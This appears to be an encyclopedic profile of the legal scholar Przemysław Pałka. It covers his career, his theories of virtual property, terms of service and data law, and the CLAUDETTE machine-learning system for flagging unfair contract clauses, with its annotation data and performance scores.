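# Przemysław Pałka: career and research on digital law and AI

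## Career and collaborators in Florence, at Yale and in Kraków

Przemysław Pałka is a Polish legal scholar who works on digital technology and private law (the law of contracts, property and liability between private parties). Pałka is an assistant professor at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and an affiliated fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project. Among people interested in AI and law, Pałka is known mostly for papers on CLAUDETTE, software that uses machine learning to flag potentially unfair clauses in the contracts of online services. Lawyers and computer scientists built it in a project at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, an intergovernmental postgraduate and research university. Pałka has also written about the ownership of objects in online games, the law of data, and the effects of "free" online services on their users' mental health. Nearly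 all of this work discusses the contracts that companies write for their users.

### Florence

Pałka took an LL.M., a master's degree in law, at the EUI in 2014 and a doctorate there in 2017, according to his Internet Policy Review author profile. His doctoral thesis, *Virtual property* (2017), is about virtual items, such as the swords and accounts that users "possess" inside an online service. The company that runs the service writes the rules for these items, partly as contract and partly as computer code. It also interprets and enforces the rules, if necessary by deleting an item or blocking an account.

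Pałka defended the thesis on 20 December 2017 before a board of four professors. His supervisor, Giovanni Sartor of the EUI, works on AI and law, and Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz, also of the EUI, works on consumer law. The other two were Roger Brownsword of King's College London, who writes on the regulation of technology, and Bartosz Brożek, a legal philosopher from the Jagiellonian University. Sartor and Micklitz have also co-authored publications with Pałka, and Brożek has co-edited a book with him.

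By the time of the defence, Pałka was already a research associate at the EUI, a staff researcher attached to particular projects. Copernicus Festival's short biography, *Przemysław Pałka*, incorrectly dates this post "2016–2016". NCN, the Polish National Science Centre, which funds basic research, lists Pałka as working at the EUI from 2016 to 2018. That fits the projects, one of which delivered its final report in 2018. Pałka coordinated and contributed to two of them, CLAUDETTE and ARTSY, a 2018 project on what businesses' use of AI means for EU consumer law.

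Pałka's research on property overlapped with the research on contracts. Parts of the thesis go back to a 2016 EUI working paper, which proposed redefining property for the digital era. In 2017, the year of the defence, Micklitz, Pałka and Yannis Panagis published an article in the *Journal of Consumer Policy* on the "digital control" of unfair terms in online services. The main CLAUDETTE paper followed in 2019, and a broader one on AI for consumer law in 2020. The thesis and these papers all study the rules that online companies set unilaterally for their users. The thesis looks at how such rules determine what happens to a player's virtual sword, and the CLAUDETTE papers use software to analyse the text of the rules.

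Terms of service are the standard contract that a user must accept to use an online service. The company drafts one text for everybody, and users don't negotiate it. In the EU, Directive 93/13, a 1993 law on consumer contracts, limits what such a text may contain. A term is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. Terms of service almost always meet the first condition, so disputes are usually about the imbalance. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stands if it can work without the term. An annex to the directive gives examples, including terms that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice and without serious grounds. A clause allowing a game company to close accounts whenever it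 likes, the kind by which a player loses the sword, comes close to that example. The annex is only indicative, so a clause that resembles an entry on it may still be fair. Software can at most flag a clause for review, and somebody with legal authority has to decide whether it is unfair.

### The people behind CLAUDETTE and ARTSY

Building a program to find unfair clauses requires lawyers who can recognise them and computer scientists who can train the program to do so. The 2019 CLAUDETTE paper has seven authors: Marco Lippi, Pałka, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia, Micklitz, Sartor and Paolo Torroni. The same seven and Agnieszka Jabłonowska wrote the article *The Force Awakens* (Lippi, Contissa and colleagues, 2020). Each person's field is the best guide to what they contributed, because the author lists don't include that information.

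Lippi and Torroni are the computer scientists. Lippi, the first author of both papers, works on machine learning and was at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in 2020; Torroni is at the University of Bologna. They had earlier worked together on argument mining, the automatic detection of claims and evidence in written text. Finding the sentence in a contract that has a particular legal function is a similar problem. The collaboration also went beyond terms of service. The Language Technologies Lab in Bologna has a page of joint publications, *Przemyslaw Palka*, which includes a paper on the automated processing of privacy policies under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Lippi and Pałka later wrote a handbook chapter, without the rest of the group, on analysing both terms of service and privacy policies.

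Contissa and Lagioia came from legal informatics, which studies computing in law and for law. Both belonged to CIRSFID, a research centre at the University of Bologna, and Lagioia was also affiliated with the EUI's law department. Sartor, who supervised Pałka's thesis on property, was a natural link to the Bologna group because he also works in legal informatics. His research includes formal models of legal reasoning.

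Micklitz contributed expertise in consumer law. A program cannot learn to spot unfair terms until someone has settled what counts as one, a doctrinal question on which Micklitz had worked for decades. An author note from the project lists him as ARTSY's principal investigator and Professor of Economic Law at the EUI. ARTSY Project's *Consumer Law in the Age of AI*, a blog post on the project's lessons, acknowledges funding from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for research on the internet.

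Jabłonowska was then a doctoral researcher in law and technology at the University of Łódź. According to the ARTSY Project, Jabłonowska was also working on the European Law Institute's draft model rules for online intermediary platforms. Jabłonowska is the first author of ARTSY's final report, *Consumer law and artificial intelligence* by Jabłonowska, Kuziemski and colleagues (2018). Four of its six authors (Jabłonowska, Micklitz, Pałka and Sartor) also co-wrote the 2020 article with the CLAUDETTE group. Lippi and Torroni had no part in the report, which is a legal and policy analysis. The two projects therefore had lawyers in common, including Pałka, who worked on AI as a tool for consumers in CLAUDETTE and on the use of AI by business in ARTSY.

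### Yale

Pałka moved to Yale Law School in 2018 and stayed until 2020, holding two fellowships at the same time. An author note by the ARTSY Project lists both.

One was the post of Fellow in Private Law at the Center for Private Law, which Daniel Markovits, a scholar of contract law, directed. The call for applicants by the Yale Law School Center for Private Law (2018) describes a full-time, residential appointment for one year with the possibility of another, so Pałka's two years correspond to one renewal. The fellow spends up to half the time running the Center, including organising its seminar, workshops and conferences and maintaining its website, and has the rest for research. Markovits and Pałka chose technology as the theme of the Seminar in Private Law in 2018 and inequality in 2019. Both themes recur in Pałka's later work, for instance in a book chapter on how standard contract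 terms distribute gains and losses among the people who sign them.

The other was a resident fellowship at the Information Society Project (ISP), a research centre on law and information technology that the constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin founded in 1997 and still directs. Yale Law School's *Information Society Project, Resident Fellowship* (2016), a call from shortly before Pałka's time, requires resident fellows to write at least two academic works a year, attend all of the centre's events and spend three full days a week on its premises. The appointment lasts a year, and fellows can apply for a second.

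Three days a week is a lot to add to a full-time job. The ISP also takes fellows who bring their own funding, such as holders of other awards, which may be how Pałka combined the two posts, although this is not covered in his biographies. Yale Law School's *The Information Society Project Fellow* (2025), the call for 2026–27, still lists two papers and three days a week among the duties, but now especially encourages projects on AI.

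Pałka is now an affiliated fellow at the ISP, a much looser tie than a resident fellowship, which is a temporary research job on site. Affiliated fellows keep a connection with the centre but earn their living elsewhere, and can hold a full-time post there. Tulane University Law School's faculty profile *Mateusz Grochowski*, for example, lists the same title for a professor in New Orleans, who could hardly also spend three days a week in New Haven.

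In 2020, unlike in his publications with the Florence group, Pałka wrote two articles alone, both for American law journals. One, on the law of data management, runs to more than eighty pages in the *Buffalo Law Review*. The other, on "algorithmic central planning", was published in *Law and Contemporary Problems*. His joint work with the Florence group continued, and *The Force Awakens* came out in January of the same year.

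### Kraków

After Yale, Pałka joined the Faculty of Law and Administration of the Jagiellonian University. The biographies give no starting date, but NCN places the move after the Yale years, so it happened in 2020 at the earliest. By March 2022, Pałka was presenting a draft from a Kraków project at a conference in Boston. Pałka has been an assistant professor throughout the time at the Jagiellonian University. In Poland, this is normally the post of *adiunkt*, a teaching and research position that requires a doctorate.

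Pałka has led two funded projects there. The first, Private Law of Data, was based at the Chair of Philosophy of Law and Legal Ethics. Norway funded it through the Norway Grants, which support projects in countries that joined the EU from 2004 on. NCN awarded the money under the POLS scheme, in a competition announced in March 2020. The funders' summary, EEA Grants' *Private Law of Data*, lists a final cost of €193,107 and a duration of 36 months. The project employed three young researchers and produced nine articles, eight book chapters and two databases, one of 100 terms of service and one of 100 privacy policies.

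The project's starting hypothesis, as the Jagiellonian University describes it, is that private law helps drive the data society, because contract and property allow companies to make their own rules for collecting and using data about people. This differs from the common account in which technology changes and the law tries to catch up. The project treats terms of service as a kind of privately made "data law", extending the thesis's interest in rules that a provider sets alone from game items to data. As part of the project, Pałka also drafted "The Phantom Menace", a critique of the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It is one of three papers named after *Star Wars* films, along with *The Force Awakens* and "The Empire Strikes Back", the 2017 article with Micklitz and Panagis.

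The second project, Consumer Law and the Attention Economy, grew at least partly out of the first. In 2022, as part of Private Law of Data, Pałka published a chapter in Polish on the "mental costs" of using platforms, Pałka's term for the unwanted emotions, habits and losses of concentration that come with "free" services. The attention economy consists of the markets for such services, whose providers earn money by holding users' attention and selling access to it. NCN funds this project too, through its OPUS scheme, with Pałka as principal investigator. According to NCN's *Consumer Law and the Attention Economy (CLAE)*, the project aims to develop a theory of the role consumer law has played in the rise of these markets and could play in regulating them, and a "regulatory playbook" of options for lawmakers. Work was under way by 20 July 2023, when Pałka gave a talk in Hamburg, *Consumer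 Costs in the Attention Economy* (2023), and described it as a kick-off paper.

Pałka has also edited two books in these years. One of them, the *Research Handbook on Law and Technology* (2023), edited with Brożek and Olia Kanevskaia, surveys the field to which most of this work belongs. Its opening chapter, *Introduction to the Research Handbook on Law and Technology* (2023), argues that "law and technology" has become a mix of discourses, methods and schools of thought. Micklitz also wrote a chapter for the book, *An outsider's view on law and technology* (2023).

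The other book is *Proportionality in EU digital law* (2024), which Pałka edited with Jan Czarnocki. Proportionality is the principle that a measure restricting a right must suit its purpose and go no further than that purpose requires. The editors ask whether the EU's digital legislation balances competing rights and interests fairly, and how far the principle can help it do so. One long chapter, *Proportionality in modern regulatory states* (2024), is more sceptical of the principle. It treats the language of proportionality partly as a way for judges to gain recognition as experts and to keep the peace in societies that share no basic moral principles.

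## Theoretical work on virtual property and data

In much of this work, Pałka asks whether existing legal concepts fit what online companies do. The thesis deals with property, a later book chapter with contract, and a 2020 article with privacy and consent.

### The deleted sword

Suppose a player pays €50 for a sword in an online game, and a month later the game company deletes it. The company says the player cheated and its terms of service allow it to remove cheaters' items. It wrote that rule, decided what counts as cheating and judged the player guilty. It could also enforce its judgment without a court or bailiff because it controls the software, a power Pałka calls "digital force". The code also limits what players can do with the sword. If it has no function for transferring a sword to another player, nobody can give one away, even if the contract permits it.

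Many rules apply to the sword, but the main difficulty, according to the thesis, is that lawyers lack the words for a meaningful debate about them. A lawyer who starts by asking who owned the sword soon gets stuck, because it isn't a physical thing and copyright in its design doesn't settle which player has this particular sword. Treating the sword as only a contractual claim against the company is also incomplete, because players trade such items with each other and with outsiders, and the contract with the company covers little of what they owe one another.

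Pałka's method for building the missing concept comes from *Redefining 'property' in the digital era* (Pałka, 2016), the working paper behind parts of the thesis. The paper proposes three steps for bringing a new kind of object into private law: clarifying the terminology, examining how the object exists, and reasoning backwards from the conditions under which anyone could enforce a right in it. It applies these steps to personal data and virtual property. It then replaces the division of things into material and immaterial with three groups: *res corporales* (physical things), *res digitales* (digital things) and *res incorporales* (incorporeal things, a category that Roman lawyers used for rights such as debts).

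Two further distinctions matter for the sword. The first is between an object and its carrier. If the company moves the game to a new server, the player still has the same sword. The second is between objects that exist by themselves and objects that exist only as long as a third party does something. Unlike a steel sword, which survives if everybody leaves it alone, the game sword disappears when the company switches off the servers.

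This makes ownership an awkward remedy. A property right mainly obliges other people not to interfere, but the player also needs the company to keep running the game. Pałka considers such a positive duty inside a property right completely new to private law. Similar arrangements exist, though usually under another name. Money in a bank account also depends on someone else's continued activity, and the law generally treats it as a claim against the bank, not as a thing the customer owns. The comparison fits the thesis's conclusion that giving users property rights might not be the best way to achieve the purposes of property.

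In another doctoral thesis from the same year, MacDonald (2017) defends the opposite view. MacDonald argues that contract law, intellectual property and consumer protection do not recognise users' expectations as legitimate, but that property law could, because virtual assets are durable, separable things with a value of their own. Durability is the weak point, since the company decides how long a virtual sword lasts. But a limited property right could forbid the company to delete one player's sword while the game is running, without requiring it to run the game for ever. Pałka's objection is much weaker against such a right than against full ownership.

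Pałka proposes a "user protection law" that would correct private law to address a new kind of inequality, as labour law does for workers and consumer law does for consumers. It could give players a right to notice, reasons and an appeal before the company deletes an item they paid for, regardless of who owns it.

Users may not need a separate body of law for that, because existing consumer law already applies to games. *EU consumer protection new principles for virtual currencies in video games*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes non-binding principles on in-game currencies that rest on three existing EU directives, including the one on unfair terms. The better argument for a new category is that consumer law generally doesn't protect people who play for a living, since EU law doesn't usually count them as consumers. The company can delete their virtual swords as easily as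 anyone else's.

### Whether terms of service are contracts

In *Terms of Service are not Contracts*, Pałka (2018) reworked part of the thesis into a bolder claim about the terms of Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Because these terms often contain no promise by the provider to do anything, Pałka denies that they are contracts for a service in the traditional sense, but leaves open whether they are contracts at all. They contain some contractual elements, such as licences for software and content, but most of the text lists what users may and may not do. The terms resemble in this respect the house rules of a shopping centre, which the owner sets because they own the building.

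Pałka argues that although providers are legally private companies, their power over users is public in nature and comes mainly from their unconstrained control of code and algorithms. He concludes that consumer law should focus mainly on what providers do with the code and less on the wording of their terms.

Courts have taken the opposite view on the first point. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the EU Court of Justice had no doubt in a 2016 case about Amazon that it could review a platform's terms for unfairness, as it would those of any other pre-formulated consumer contract. Directive 93/13 applies to contracts, so a user who persuaded a court that the terms are not a contract would lose the directive's protection against unfair terms. CLAUDETTE, which Pałka was working on in the same period, depends on that directive. The claim that the terms are not a contract is also harder to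 defend for the sword than for Facebook, because the player paid for a particular item.

The chapter's claim about power does not depend on its claim about contracts. Woods (2024), in *The New Social Contracts*, calls terms of service contracts but still describes them as something like public law for the internet, without oversight. *A Contractual Approach To Social Media Governance* goes further and uses contract law to impose duties of fairness and diligence on platforms. If that works, calling the terms contracts gives users grounds to sue. Pałka presented the chapter as an invitation to rethink lawyers' preconceptions rather than as a doctrinal argument, and it is most convincing when read that way. Pałka (2023), in *Terms of Injustice*, later compared terms of service to offline "boilerplate", the standard small print of ordinary contracts, but insisted on some critical differences.

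### What one person's data costs another

Companies also derive their right to use personal data largely from terms that users accept without negotiating. In *Data Management Law for the 2020s*, Pałka (2020) argues that this acceptance is not enough to justify using the data, however well users understand the terms, because this use also affects other people.

The main example concerns two invented shoppers, Amy and Barbara. Amy never reveals her income online, but her Facebook friends boast about well-paid jobs, she watches videos about golf, and she searches for piano classes for children. A company that holds data about millions of other people can learn which habits go with which incomes, and infer that Amy probably earns more than $100,000. Barbara's habits suggest a low income. A firm makes widgets for $10 each and would charge everyone $15 in a shop. Online, it charges Amy $20 and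 Barbara $11, which raises its total profit on the two sales from $10 to $11.

Even if the people whose data made this possible read every word of the privacy policy, they had no authority to agree to Amy's higher price. This is the strongest step in the article, and it doesn't depend on how carelessly people click "accept".

Calling the result a "cost" needs more argument, because Barbara gained from the same inference and Pałka admits that some people will think it fair for the rich to subsidise the poor. A single stranger's disclosure also doesn't make much difference, since the pattern would survive without it. It is therefore odd to blame individuals for sharing, but the case for common rules is stronger, because no individual can protect Amy by refusing to share. The prices are made up to explain how the harm could arise, and somebody would have to measure how often it does.

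Pałka finds the beginnings of a better approach in a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US health secretary. The committee wanted organisations to tell the public what data they held and how they used it, so that legislators could debate the limits. In Pałka's history, the US later turned this public notice into privacy policies that individuals accept, and left the limits to the market. Europe kept many of the 1973 safeguards, eventually in the GDPR, but based them on the individual's human rights. Pałka concedes that the report's direct influence on European law is hard to prove. The evidence is a shared structure and vocabulary, including terms such as "data subject".

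Three shifts follow from this diagnosis. The first is from privacy to the "social costs of data management", which include manipulation, exclusion and unwelcome prices. An employer might show a job advertisement only to people like Amy, so Barbara would never know that the job existed. Pałka also separates the disclosure of data from their use. Someone who enjoys Dutch marching music may not want colleagues to find out, but may still be glad when Spotify uses this data to suggest Belgian marches.

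Another reason for this shift is that a company can target people without knowing who they are. It only needs a random number for each browser and a record of how that browser's user behaves. Privacy law protects "identified or identifiable" people, so Pałka expects much of this targeting to fall outside it. That claim is too strong for the EU, because the GDPR's definition, which Pałka quotes in a footnote, covers people whom a company can identify by "an online identifier", and a number attached to a browser may well be one.

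The second shift is from individual interests and contracts to collective interests and regulation. Companies would have to publish exactly which data they analyse, for what purposes, and with whom they share them, without vague terms such as "including" or "may". These notices might run to hundreds of pages, but Pałka points out that journalists, activists and authorities could use machine learning to read them, and cites CLAUDETTE as evidence. The notices would also no longer be contracts. They would state what a company does, as a food label lists ingredients, and legislation would determine what the company is allowed to do.

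The third shift is from technocratic to political decisions. Pałka uses "technocratic" to mean leaving the choice to economists with a theory of efficiency or to lawyers with a theory of human rights. He argues that legislators should instead decide issue by issue, and might well allow personalised prices for clothes but not for medicines. They could regulate the data, for instance by banning the use of shopping behaviour to target political messages, or regulate the practice, for instance by banning personalised prices, which would also remove one reason to collect the data.

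This is the least developed of the three. Pałka wants candidates' platforms and public debate to address these questions, but he doesn't explain how a legislature would overcome the lobbying that may have helped produce the American model. A majority could also vote to put the costs on people like Barbara. Pałka accepts that human rights set limits nobody should cross, so some of the work remains with human rights lawyers.

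Salomé Viljoen's *Democratic Data*, circulated in draft a year later, makes a similar demand for collective decisions on different grounds. Viljoen thinks of data as a relation between people. A user has a "vertical" relation with the company and "horizontal" relations with everyone who shares the relevant features. The most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn about whole populations, so effects on third parties are the point of the business. Viljoen therefore criticises accounts that treat these effects as a by-product or an externality (in economics, a cost that falls on outsiders to a deal). Pałka's "social costs" are externalities in this sense.

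Viljoen and Pałka also differ on what makes a use of data wrong. Viljoen's test is whether it creates or amplifies social inequality. Charging Amy more than Barbara might pass that test, and charging Barbara more would probably fail. Pałka also considers the reversed prices, but leaves the judgment to politics. Viljoen's account gives legislators more guidance, but only if they already accept its egalitarian premise. It also includes a theory of socially beneficial data production, whereas Pałka's vocabulary of costs is mostly useful for deciding what to restrict.

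Defenders of individual control start from the person the data describe. GenerationLibre (2018), which argues for a property right in personal data, welcomes the GDPR because it treats companies as "guardians" rather than owners of data and lets people take their data to another service. GenerationLibre sees individual ownership as the logical conclusion of this approach and suggests running such a system on a blockchain with "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The US Federal Trade Commission made an older economic case in the 1990s, arguing that well-targeted offers save sellers money and buyers time, and that people who dislike a company's data practices can go elsewhere.

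Individual control is attractive because people want different things and no majority can give away what belongs to one of them. It works well against a company that trains facial recognition on somebody's holiday photo, but it doesn't help Amy. If all the strangers in the example owned their data, they could sell them, and she would still pay $20. Existing law addresses this problem somewhat more than the dispute suggests. Pałka notes that a person who lets a company process data on their own political opinions does not permit it to process data on anybody else's. That rule covers only a few sensitive categories, and income isn't one of them.

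### Planning by algorithm

In *Algorithmic Central Planning*, Pałka (2020) considers what the growth of corporate data means for central economic planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is spread among millions of people. Pałka replies that Hayek's argument depended on the technology of the time, and discusses four objections to planning.

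| Objection | Pałka's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can gather the knowledge. | Smartphones, ratings and connected machines already collect it. |
| No algorithm could allocate the resources. | Machine learning can find the best allocation once a planner has the data and a goal. |
| The calculation is too big. | Computers keep getting faster, and thousands can share the work. |
| A plan on paper changes nothing. | Phones pass on instructions, and drones and self-driving cars may soon deliver the goods. |

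The second answer is the weakest. Predicting which film someone will enjoy does not determine how much steel should go to hospitals and how much to railways. The first is also incomplete, since much of what companies know about preferences comes from watching people choose among goods with prices, and a planned economy would have fewer such choices to watch. Pałka says explicitly that he does not claim to prove that planning would outperform the market. The possibility that it could is enough to raise the question of whether people value markets because they are efficient or because they leave people free.

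Pałka makes the choice hard by describing a pleasant planned day. An algorithm picks the person's alarm tune, breakfast, work and evening date, and nearly always gets them right. The person can complain and have the next day's dinner changed from salmon to beef. The algorithm occasionally offers a choice, but choosing is tiring and gives worse results, so the person stops doing it. This planned economy would become authoritarian because it worked well, whereas earlier ones did so as they failed.

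Pałka worries that people could end up with lives fully planned by algorithms without ever deciding to, and borrows a comparison from the judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi. A century ago, New Haven had one of the largest collections of eighteenth-century houses in the United States, and now it has three. Each demolition made sense by itself, as might each decision to hand a choice over to an algorithm. The law could slow this process by limiting data collection, enforcing competition rules or banning some kinds of marketing. It could also distinguish advertisements that inform people from those that manipulate them. Pałka thinks a fully planned life would be immoral but doesn't base the argument on that, and asks only that society choose consciously. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute likewise argues that the cases for markets based on freedom and efficiency are both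 under strain, and mentions algorithmic planning as a possible rival.

### What arguments from concepts can settle

Some of these claims need no empirical evidence. If one person's consent cannot bind another, better privacy notices will not change that. The distinction between things that persist by themselves and things that someone has to maintain also needs no such evidence, and it would help a judge deciding a dispute over the deleted sword. Pałka has continued this kind of work. The Jagiellonian University's page for the Private Law of Data project lists a planned article on what the word "data" refers to in law.

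A legislator can't decide which rule to adopt from a distinction alone, though, and several of Pałka's other premises are factual. One concerns whether personalised prices are common. Another is that platforms' terms often contain no promises by the provider, which anyone can check by reading enough of them.

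## Experiments and surveys on unfair terms in online contracts

Most people cannot manage all the reading needed to check what online contracts contain. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Pałka et al., 2019) cites an estimate that an internet user would need over 200 hours a year to read privacy policies alone. Pałka has worked on software that automates part of this reading, and has surveyed a hundred terms of service with Katarzyna Wiśniewska of the Jagiellonian University.

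### What a lawyer does before a case

Directive 93/13 provides two ways of fighting an unfair term. In individual control, a consumer goes to court over a dispute, and the court examines the term. Most consumers never sue, and a player who has lost a €50 sword probably won't either. The directive therefore also allows abstract control, in which a consumer organisation or public agency challenges a term without a consumer dispute. Countries differ in who may do this and whether the company risks a fine, but each has a body that can act. Unfair terms still remained common in online contracts, and Lippi and colleagues point out that these bodies may not have the resources to pursue them.

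In *The empire strikes back*, Micklitz, Palka and Panagis (2017) divided a lawyer's work in preparing a case against unfair terms into four tasks: finding and choosing the contracts, searching them for suspect clauses, assessing whether those clauses are unfair, and drafting the case. They automated only the search, so that lawyers could start from a short list of sentences instead of the whole contract.

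Their program used a dictionary of expressions and rules of the form "if the input is X, then the output is Y". For example, a rule might mark any sentence containing both "terminate" and "at any time". Such rules are easy to inspect, but they miss wordings their writers did not foresee.

The program had a recall of 1, which means that it found all the unfair sentences it was tested on. In a footnote to *The Empire Strikes Back*, the researchers explain that these were the clauses they had detected while annotating the same contracts, and that other readers might have chosen differently. People who write rules with the contracts in front of them can also add a rule for each clause they missed. A program that flags every sentence also has a recall of 1. A harder test needs contracts that the program has never seen and a measure of false alarms.

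### Fifty contracts, sentence by sentence

CLAUDETTE replaced the hand-written rules with machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples which wordings matter. After a trial on 20 contracts, the group collected the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Google, Netflix, Uber and World of Warcraft. If a company had several versions, they used the latest one for European customers.

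The contracts contained 12,011 sentences, and the annotators found a potentially unfair clause in 1,032 of them. The share ranged from 3.3% of sentences in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in those of TrueCaller, a caller-identification app. Five of the eight categories of clause came from earlier work by the legal scholars Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak, and the group added arbitration, content removal and "contract by using".

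| Category | What the clause does | Clauses | Contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limitation of liability | Limits or excludes the provider's duty to pay damages | 296 | 49 |
| Unilateral termination | Lets the provider suspend or end the service | 236 | 48 |
| Unilateral change | Lets the provider alter the service or the terms | 188 | 49 |
| Content removal | Lets the provider delete users' content, including in-app purchases | 118 | 45 |
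| Contract by using | Binds consumers merely because they use the service | 117 | 48 |
| Choice of law | Applies a foreign law to the contract | 70 | 47 |
| Jurisdiction | Sends disputes to courts far from the consumer's home | 68 | 40 |
| Arbitration | Sends disputes to a private arbitrator before any court | 44 | 28 |

The clauses add up to more than 1,032 because one sentence can belong to several categories.

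The annotators also graded each relevant passage as 1 (clearly fair), 2 (potentially unfair) or 3 (clearly unfair). They gave a 3 to the first part of Dropbox's jurisdiction clause, which sends all court proceedings to San Francisco County, California, because the EU Court of Justice had already ruled against clauses that take disputes away from the consumer's home. They gave a 1 to the next sentence, which makes an exception for people whose national law lets them sue locally, such as EU residents.

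For other categories, the grade depended on how much freedom the company kept. Facebook's right to remove posts it believed broke its rules received a 2, and Spotify's right to remove users' content "for any or no reason" a 3. By this standard, a clause letting a game company delete suspected cheaters' swords would get a 2, and one letting it delete anyone's sword without a reason would get a 3.

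### How the classifiers work

The program's main task was to detect sentences containing a clause of grade 2 or 3. The group compared eight methods, most based on support vector machines, a standard technique for sorting items into two classes.

An SVM needs numbers, so the program first turns each sentence into a long list of them, *x*, with one entry for every word and two-word phrase in the vocabulary. An entry is zero if the phrase is absent. Otherwise it grows with the number of times the phrase occurs, and rare phrases count for more than common ones. The list also covers parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The SVM then calculates

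score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *w* holds a weight for each entry and *b* is a constant, and it flags the sentence if the score is above zero. Training consists of finding the weights that leave the widest possible gap between the fair and unfair examples, with a penalty for examples on the wrong side. Phrases such as "sole discretion", "any time" and "terminate your" turned out to be strong signs of an unfair clause.

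The researchers trained the methods on 49 contracts and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until every contract had been tested. This is fairer than mixing the sentences from all the contracts together, because a company often repeats its own phrases, and a program trained on half of Spotify's contract would have an advantage on the other half.

The scores below come from a preprint of the paper *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018). Precision is the share of flagged sentences that the annotators also marked as unfair. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

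| Method | How it decides | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single SVM | Looks for any unfair clause | 0.729 | 0.830 | 0.769 |
| Eight SVMs | One per category; flags if any of them does | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| Tree kernels | Compares the grammatical structure of sentences | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| Sequence SVM | Labels all sentences of a contract together, in order | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.758 |
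| Eight sequence SVMs | The same, with one per category | 0.848 | 0.720 | 0.772 |
| Convolutional network | Neural network that looks at short runs of words | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| LSTM | Neural network that reads words in order | 0.696 | 0.723 | 0.698 |
| Ensemble | Flags if at least three of the five SVM-based methods do | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.806 |
| Flag everything | Marks every sentence | 0.123 | 1.000 | 0.217 |

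The ensemble did best because its members made different mistakes, so a majority could often correct a single method's error. The neural networks did worst, probably because they had too little training data. The public website, where anyone could paste in a contract, ran the eight SVMs instead of the ensemble, which was slower and only slightly more accurate.

After the researchers dropped fragments of fewer than five words, 9,414 sentences remained, so an average contract had about 188, of which about 21 were potentially unfair. The ensemble would flag about 20 sentences in such a contract, 16 or 17 of them correctly, and miss about 4. These numbers are approximate because the published scores are averages over contracts of different lengths.

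A lawyer at a consumer organisation could therefore read 20 sentences instead of 188 and still find most of the material for a case. The 4 missed clauses matter less to that lawyer than to a consumer who assumes that unmarked sentences are safe. Finding those 4 clauses would mean reading the other 168 sentences.

In a separate experiment, SVMs sorted sentences already known to be unfair into the eight categories, which was generally easier. F1 was 0.970 for jurisdiction but only 0.745 for content removal, the category most relevant to the deleted sword.

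### What the scores depend on

The scores measure how closely the system's labels matched the annotators', and a court might disagree with both. The annotators always gave "unilateral change" and "contract by using" clauses a 2, because there was a good argument against them but the EU Court of Justice had not yet ruled on them. These two categories account for 305 of the 1,137 clauses in the table.

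Three annotators wrote the guidelines together and revised the labels several times, partly after looking at the mistakes of early versions of the program. This is a sensible way to find human errors, but it probably also raised the program's scores a little, because people who recheck only the labels that differ from the program's answers tend to move them towards those answers. The group later annotated ten more contracts to measure how well the annotators agreed.

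Even correct labels can leave out relevant context. The first part of Dropbox's clause is labelled unfair in the data, although the next sentence removes the problem for European consumers. Lippi and colleagues mention this difficulty and planned to work on it. Fairness can also depend on facts outside the contract. A right for both sides to end the contract at any time may be fair for a free news app, but unfair if the user would lose purchased apps or an email address.

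The 50 contracts also came mostly from large platforms, whose lawyers use similar language. A small web shop may phrase the same clause differently. Companies could also try to reword clauses so that the software misses them. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator*, cite a 2022 experiment in which small changes to the input misled classifiers of this kind.

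Members of the group also worked on a different weakness, which is that flagging a clause doesn't explain what is wrong with it. *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (Singhal, Anish and colleagues, 2023) describes two attempts to address this, one of which added legal reasons to CLAUDETTE's output. Reasons would help a lawyer dismiss a false alarm quickly.

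### Privacy policies

In 2018, weeks after the GDPR began to apply, the group tried the approach on privacy policies. *CLAUDETTE meets GDPR* (Contissa, Docter and colleagues, 2018), funded by the European consumer organisation BEUC, examined 14 policies, including those of Google, Amazon and Epic Games. The researchers checked whether each policy gave all the required information, described lawful uses of data and used clear language.

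They marked 401 of 3,658 sentences (11.0%) as unclear and 1,240 (33.9%) as potentially unlawful, and concluded that none of the 14 policies met the GDPR's requirements. They added that they were not claiming to have shown that any company had broken the law.

People made all of these assessments. The researchers also trained classifiers on the labelled sentences and found the results promising, but wanted a much larger data set. Two days after the report's date, BEUC's *Research suggests privacy policies of leading online companies do not fully respect GDPR* (2018) described the automated evaluator as still being trained, so the study is better evidence about the policies than about the software.

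Privacy policies are harder to check with a program that reads one sentence at a time, because some of their faults are omissions. The GDPR requires companies to tell people that they can complain to a supervisory authority. If a policy omits this, there is no sentence to flag. A program would have to search the whole document for each required item and report any that are missing. The publication list of NLP Unibo, a language technology group in Bologna, includes a 2019 paper by Pałka and others on the challenges of "omission, context and multilingualism" in these policies. Researchers have since extended CLAUDETTE's approach to several languages, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), a study that uses language models to match platforms' terms to an EU list of reasons for removing content.

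### Language models on the same data

The 2019 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the labelled contracts are still used to test newer systems. Comparing the results takes some care because researchers have changed the mix of sentences and the scoring method.

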